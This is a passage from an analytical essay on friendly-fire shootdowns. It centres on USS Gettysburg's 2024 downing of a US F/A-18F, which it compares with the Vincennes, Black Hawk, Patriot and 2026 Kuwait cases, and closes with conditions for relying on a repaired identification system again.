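| Flight plan | Planned without Gettysburg, and never sent to every unit involved | No clear idea of when aircraft would return |
| Radio | Some calls went unanswered | A belief that every friendly aircraft had landed |

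These faults removed the evidence that the jet was friendly, but none of them made it look like a missile. Without that evidence, the crew relied on what they expected to see. According to The Washington Times (2025), the operators who had just come on watch did not know about the IFF malfunction. They would therefore have treated a missing reply as evidence about the aircraft, when it was largely a result of the malfunction on their own ship.

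The belief that all friendly aircraft had landed may have done as much harm as the faults. A crew that expects almost no friendly aircraft needs very strong evidence to recognise one, just as most alarms are false when the event they warn of is rare.

Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, had some reason to doubt that belief and check again who was still in the air, because he knew that the flying programme had changed. He told investigators that the reassignment of the strike jets surprised him, and he called his superiors that night to object.

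Contrary evidence existed elsewhere. At 11:25, the strike group's lawyer noticed blue tracks, which mark friendly aircraft, on what others had labelled an anti-ship missile. The Washington Times cites a finding that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly. This evidence was lost between one screen and another, and again between the radio call and an order to stop. Both missiles left the ship within about a minute, so a faster order would have had very little time to prevent the second launch, but it could have protected the third jet much sooner.

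The recorded speeds are also worth checking. The first jet was approaching the carrier to land, and an aircraft doing so may slow to 70 metres per second, while a subsonic cruise missile flies at roughly 250. If Gettysburg's track showed the jet slowing, the crew had evidence against its being a missile that did not depend on IFF or Link 16.

Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an unofficial commentary, describes a last safeguard that should have worked even then, an automatic Mode 5 challenge before every missile launch. A valid reply from the target blocks the launch. If this is right, the safeguard has a serious weakness. It blocks a shot only when a valid reply gets through, so a fault in the ship's IFF can both remove the evidence that the target is friendly and disable the final check. A safer design would test the interrogator first, perhaps against a known friendly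 aircraft, and warn the captain if the test failed.

### What the investigators concluded

Despite the faults, the Navy's investigators judged the captain's decision to fire wrong, given everything available to him. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes them calling it "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, and that the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot. The Navy had removed Hodges from command in January 2025.

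Investigators traced much of the confusion to the months before the incident. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days. A strike group staff officer told investigators that two days left no chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

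Short summaries of the case often omit the equipment faults. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little joint training, poor cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for colleagues speaking up to stop a mistake. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. An article in The Aviationist states that no mechanical failures contributed, but later describes malfunctions in the ship's IFF and the E-2D's radar. A commander who read only the summary would order more training without having the software fixed.

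### Correct data misread, and wrong data believed

The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its recordings showed an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civil code, but crew members reported a descending aircraft and took it for an F-14 fighter. The sensors were right, so a better radar would not have helped, but a display that plainly showed whether the aircraft was climbing might have prevented the error.

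Gettysburg had much newer equipment than Vincennes. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes it as the first ship of its class to complete a deep modernisation, which included its air defences. Its crew still mistook a friendly aircraft for a threat, but the two cases need different repairs because people aboard Vincennes misreported accurate data, while some of the most important data never appeared on the screen aboard Gettysburg.

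On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The F-15 pilots received no reliable reply identifying the helicopters as friendly, flew past to identify them visually, and mistook them for Iraqi ones. GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident* explains that the F-15s' job was to enter the area first and make sure no hostile aircraft were there. The Black Hawks were already inside. The attack went ahead even though the crew of the AWACS, a radar aircraft supporting the mission, knew about the helicopters.

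The Black Hawk case shows why pilots should not treat a visual check as conclusive. Two pilots who expect no friendly helicopters and see the same shape from the same angle can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement adds little evidence. A radio report of the helicopters' position would have been more useful than another look.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot system's software itself misclassified two friendly jets as incoming missiles. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18C on 2 April, killing the pilot. The operators had only seconds to challenge a label that, if correct, meant they were about to be attacked. Telling them to be more sceptical would not have given them more time or a second source of information.

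Between those two losses, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery's radar and damaged it, though nobody was hurt. The cockpit warning had correctly indicated that a radar was tracking the aircraft, but the radar belonged to the pilot's own side.

| Case | What the equipment provided | What people believed | Repair that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Correct height and civil code | A descending fighter | Show changes in height clearly, and practise challenging reports |
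| Black Hawks, 1994 | No reliable IFF reply, while another crew knew about the helicopters | Iraqi helicopters | Pass known friendly positions to the shooter |
| Patriot batteries, 2003 | A false missile label | An incoming missile | Correct the classification rules and add an independent source |
| F-16 and Patriot, 2003 | A correct warning of a tracking radar | An enemy radar | Tell pilots where friendly radars are |
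| Gettysburg, 2024 | Missing friendly replies and position reports | Incoming cruise missiles | Repair IFF and Link 16, report faults and share the flight plan |

In most of these cases, another group had a fact that the shooter lacked, which is the best argument for asking the fourth question in the method. Investigators who examined only the shooter's screen would often find the decision reasonable and miss that someone two rooms or 100 kilometres away had information showing it was wrong.

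### Two losses in 2026

Three F-15Es went down over Kuwait shortly after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, stated in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks. All six crew members survived. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and CENTCOM left the cause to an investigation.

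The first theory in the press was ground-based missiles, but within two days people familiar with the case told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single pilot fired three missiles. If so, the three losses probably came from one mistaken identification that nobody corrected between shots, and counting them as three independent failures would exaggerate how often identification goes wrong.

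A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the crews' survival suggested the missiles were small heat-seekers fired from behind. A pilot close enough to fire them might have been able to see the jets in daylight, so investigators should establish whether he looked and what he saw. They should also find out whether the F-15Es were transmitting IFF replies and whether the Kuwaiti fighter could read them. Fear may also have played a part, since an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before.

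*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in September that the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, lists the three US F-15Es as friendly-fire losses. The listing supports that classification but does not explain the error or confirm who fired, and no official findings on the cause have become public.

The evidence on why an F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 is weaker still. Townhall's *US F-16 Goes Down Near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) collects early reports, in which CNN's sources pointed to hostile fire and an official told the Washington Post that a surface-to-air missile had probably hit the jet. But The Straits Times' *US F-16 fighter jet goes down near Iran* reports that Reuters' source called the cause unclear.

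A day later, the leading explanation had changed to friendly fire. Gordon (2026), in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*, cites people familiar with the initial review who believed that another American fighter had shot the F-16 down. According to Arab News' *Iran's military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash*, Iran's military headquarters blamed an American F-16, citing its own air defence data, and an Iranian news agency withdrew its claim that Iran had shot the jet down. Iran had a motive to deny responsibility, because the United States had responded to an attack on a helicopter in June with a wave of strikes. CENTCOM had confirmed only an emergency ejection near Oman and an investigation into its cause.

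Friendly fire is therefore the leading unofficial explanation for the F-16, but it has not been established. The quick reversal is a good reason not to change identification rules based on first reports. Online retellings that cite a "declassified" report without identifying it deserve no weight, because nobody can check them against the original.

### Tower 22 and the opposite error

A crew can also mistake an enemy for a friend. On 28 January 2024, a drone struck Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding dozens. Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, reported the next day that the attacking drone had flown in low while an American drone was returning to the base. Two unnamed officials thought the defenders might have confused the two drones, and that this was why nobody tried to shoot the attacking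 one down.

That explanation was preliminary and should not be accepted as the cause unless the later investigation supports it. The right fix depends on whether anybody detected the attacking drone. If operators saw it and labelled it friendly, they need a better way to tell returning drones from others. If it flew below the radar's view, nobody misidentified it, and the base instead needs a sensor that can detect low-flying objects.

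Tower 22 matters to every inquiry into friendly fire because the obvious response, a stricter rule for shooting, makes the opposite error of failing to shoot at an enemy more likely. Investigators should therefore test any new rule on recorded attacks as well as on recorded friendly fire incidents.

Better information can reduce both errors at once. If operators know how many friendly drones are coming, when each is due and on which route, they can more easily notice a second contact behind the first. The same information about their own aircraft would have helped Gettysburg's crew recognise that some were still returning.

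### Did Gettysburg's crew fail, or did the system fail them?

The case against the crew starts with the investigators' conclusion that the strike group had enough time and information to decide correctly. They also concluded that key people skipped steps that would have prevented the shots, and that the captain could have understood and reduced the equipment problems. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF software fault affected ships across the fleet, not just Gettysburg, and more than 30 warships had taken part in the fighting. If a faulty IFF were enough to cause a shootdown, there would probably have been more shootdowns.

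But the comparison with other ships would be fair only if their crews had also faced returning jets and incoming missiles with an unreliable data link, reduced radar coverage and a watch that had just changed, and probably few did. A safeguard can be missing on 30 ships and matter only on the one that faces those conditions.

The case against the system starts with the operators on watch, who had not been told about an IFF fault and so could not allow for it. They had not helped to plan the strikes and had spent little time working with the pilots they were supposed to protect. *Friend or Foe* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1989) describes a long-standing convention that also worked against the aircrew, under which an aircraft that failed to prove itself friendly could expect to come under fire. That rule is harsh even when the equipment works. When the ship's own equipment is faulty, a pilot can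 do everything right and still not be identified as friendly.

Senior officers accepted part of this argument. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group from the state of its equipment and its crews' proficiency. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, also pointed to deficient equipment and poorly trained watchstanders in comments to Task & Purpose, but he still considered the order to fire inappropriate.

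Much of the dispute is about the word "available". The investigators judged the decision to fire against all the information available to the captain, which was more than he had in mind at the time. They also found that he had low awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him recover it. The decision was wrong given all the available information, but it may have seemed necessary to a man who believed that missiles were approaching his ship. It is right to judge a commander by all the available information, because his job includes making sure that it reaches him, but this standard is less useful for predicting what the next captain will do.

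The Navy could help to answer that by putting ten crews who don't know the case through a replay of the recorded night, with the same faults and the same incomplete briefing, and mixing in nights when the contacts really are missiles. If eight crews fire on the jets, replacing the captain would solve very little, but if only one does, the captain's decisions deserve more of the blame. Ten crews would give only a rough answer, since even if none of them fired, the true rate of firing could be as high as 26 per cent. The replay would still be better evidence than the opinions of people who already know how the night ended.

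On the public evidence, both the crew and their superiors were at fault. The crew had a fair chance to avoid the shots, because other people could see that the jets were friendly and the rules gave them ways to intervene. But their superiors had sent them into combat with so many weakened safeguards that a serious mistake was foreseeable. The next crew will need a working IFF and a flight plan they have seen, and neither discipline nor a software patch alone would provide both.

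### Before relying on the system again

Commanders should require four things before they restore a system to full use.

Before crews rely on the system again, engineers should have identified the fault and be able to reproduce it and show that it explains the recorded evidence. "IFF was unreliable" describes only a symptom, and the remedy depends on the fault. A reply that never reached the antenna needs a different remedy from one that the computer received but did not display. If the cause remains unknown, as in the two F-16C crashes in South Korea, the limits on the system should stay in place.

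**They have tested the fix on the recorded event.** The corrected software should label the returning jets as friendly, or at least warn that it cannot identify them. It must also still recognise the real missiles recorded that night, because software that labelled everything friendly would pass the first check. Engineers should then vary the replay, for example by delaying a reply or removing the data link, to make sure the fix works for more than one sequence of events.

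Intermittent faults need repeated tests. If a fault appears in one run out of five, testers need about 14 clean runs in a row to be reasonably sure it is gone. The runs also need to include the conditions that set off the fault, such as the radio traffic of a night in combat, which quiet runs in harbour would not reproduce.

Before crews rely on the system again, they need to know what the old fault looked like on their screens, which version of the software they now have and which weaknesses remain. The experiments on early errors and trust suggest that without this information, crews may go on doubting a repaired system, or trust it again only because time has passed. Saying nothing can also do harm. Air Force Times reports that the aircrew were upset because they saw no action to prevent a repeat, and details of the shootdown ended up on social media.

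Interim limits apply until the fix is installed. While IFF is unreliable, for instance, a ship could treat "no reply" as no evidence, have returning aircraft follow a fixed route and height, and require a second source before firing at anything on that route. A subsonic missile that appears 30 kilometres away and flies at 250 metres per second takes two minutes to arrive, which leaves time for a 20-second check. At 1,000 metres per second, a missile takes 30 seconds, and the same check would use two-thirds of that time. The second-source requirement should therefore apply only to slower contacts on the return route.

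An enemy who discovered the corridor could send a missile along it. Changing the route each day would make that harder, but each change adds a risk that a ship not involved in the planning will miss it.

The Navy's public response meets these conditions only in part. Officials told reporters in December 2025 that they had identified the fleet-wide IFF problem and had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to correct deficiencies in the Aegis air-defence system. They said they were "on a path" to clearing the remaining software faults, so at least some of the work was unfinished a year after the shootdown. The Navy's centre for surface warfare training was also leading 15 initiatives to retrain crews.

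The spending and the number of initiatives measure effort. The spending does not show whether the new software recognises the two Super Hornets in a replay, and 15 initiatives could include a great deal of training or very little. More useful figures would be the share of ships with the corrected version installed, the number of replays without a misidentification, and how often retrained crews hold fire on returning jets while still stopping real missiles. Heavy redactions keep outsiders from judging much of this, but the Navy could publish some of those results without revealing how to defeat the system.

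Commanders can also resume relying on a system for one kind of action at a time. Operators might first use a repaired IFF to decide where to point a sensor, then to decide which contacts to intercept, and only later as evidence for firing. Each ship would need its own check, because Gettysburg's repairs don't fix a sister ship that still carries the old software.
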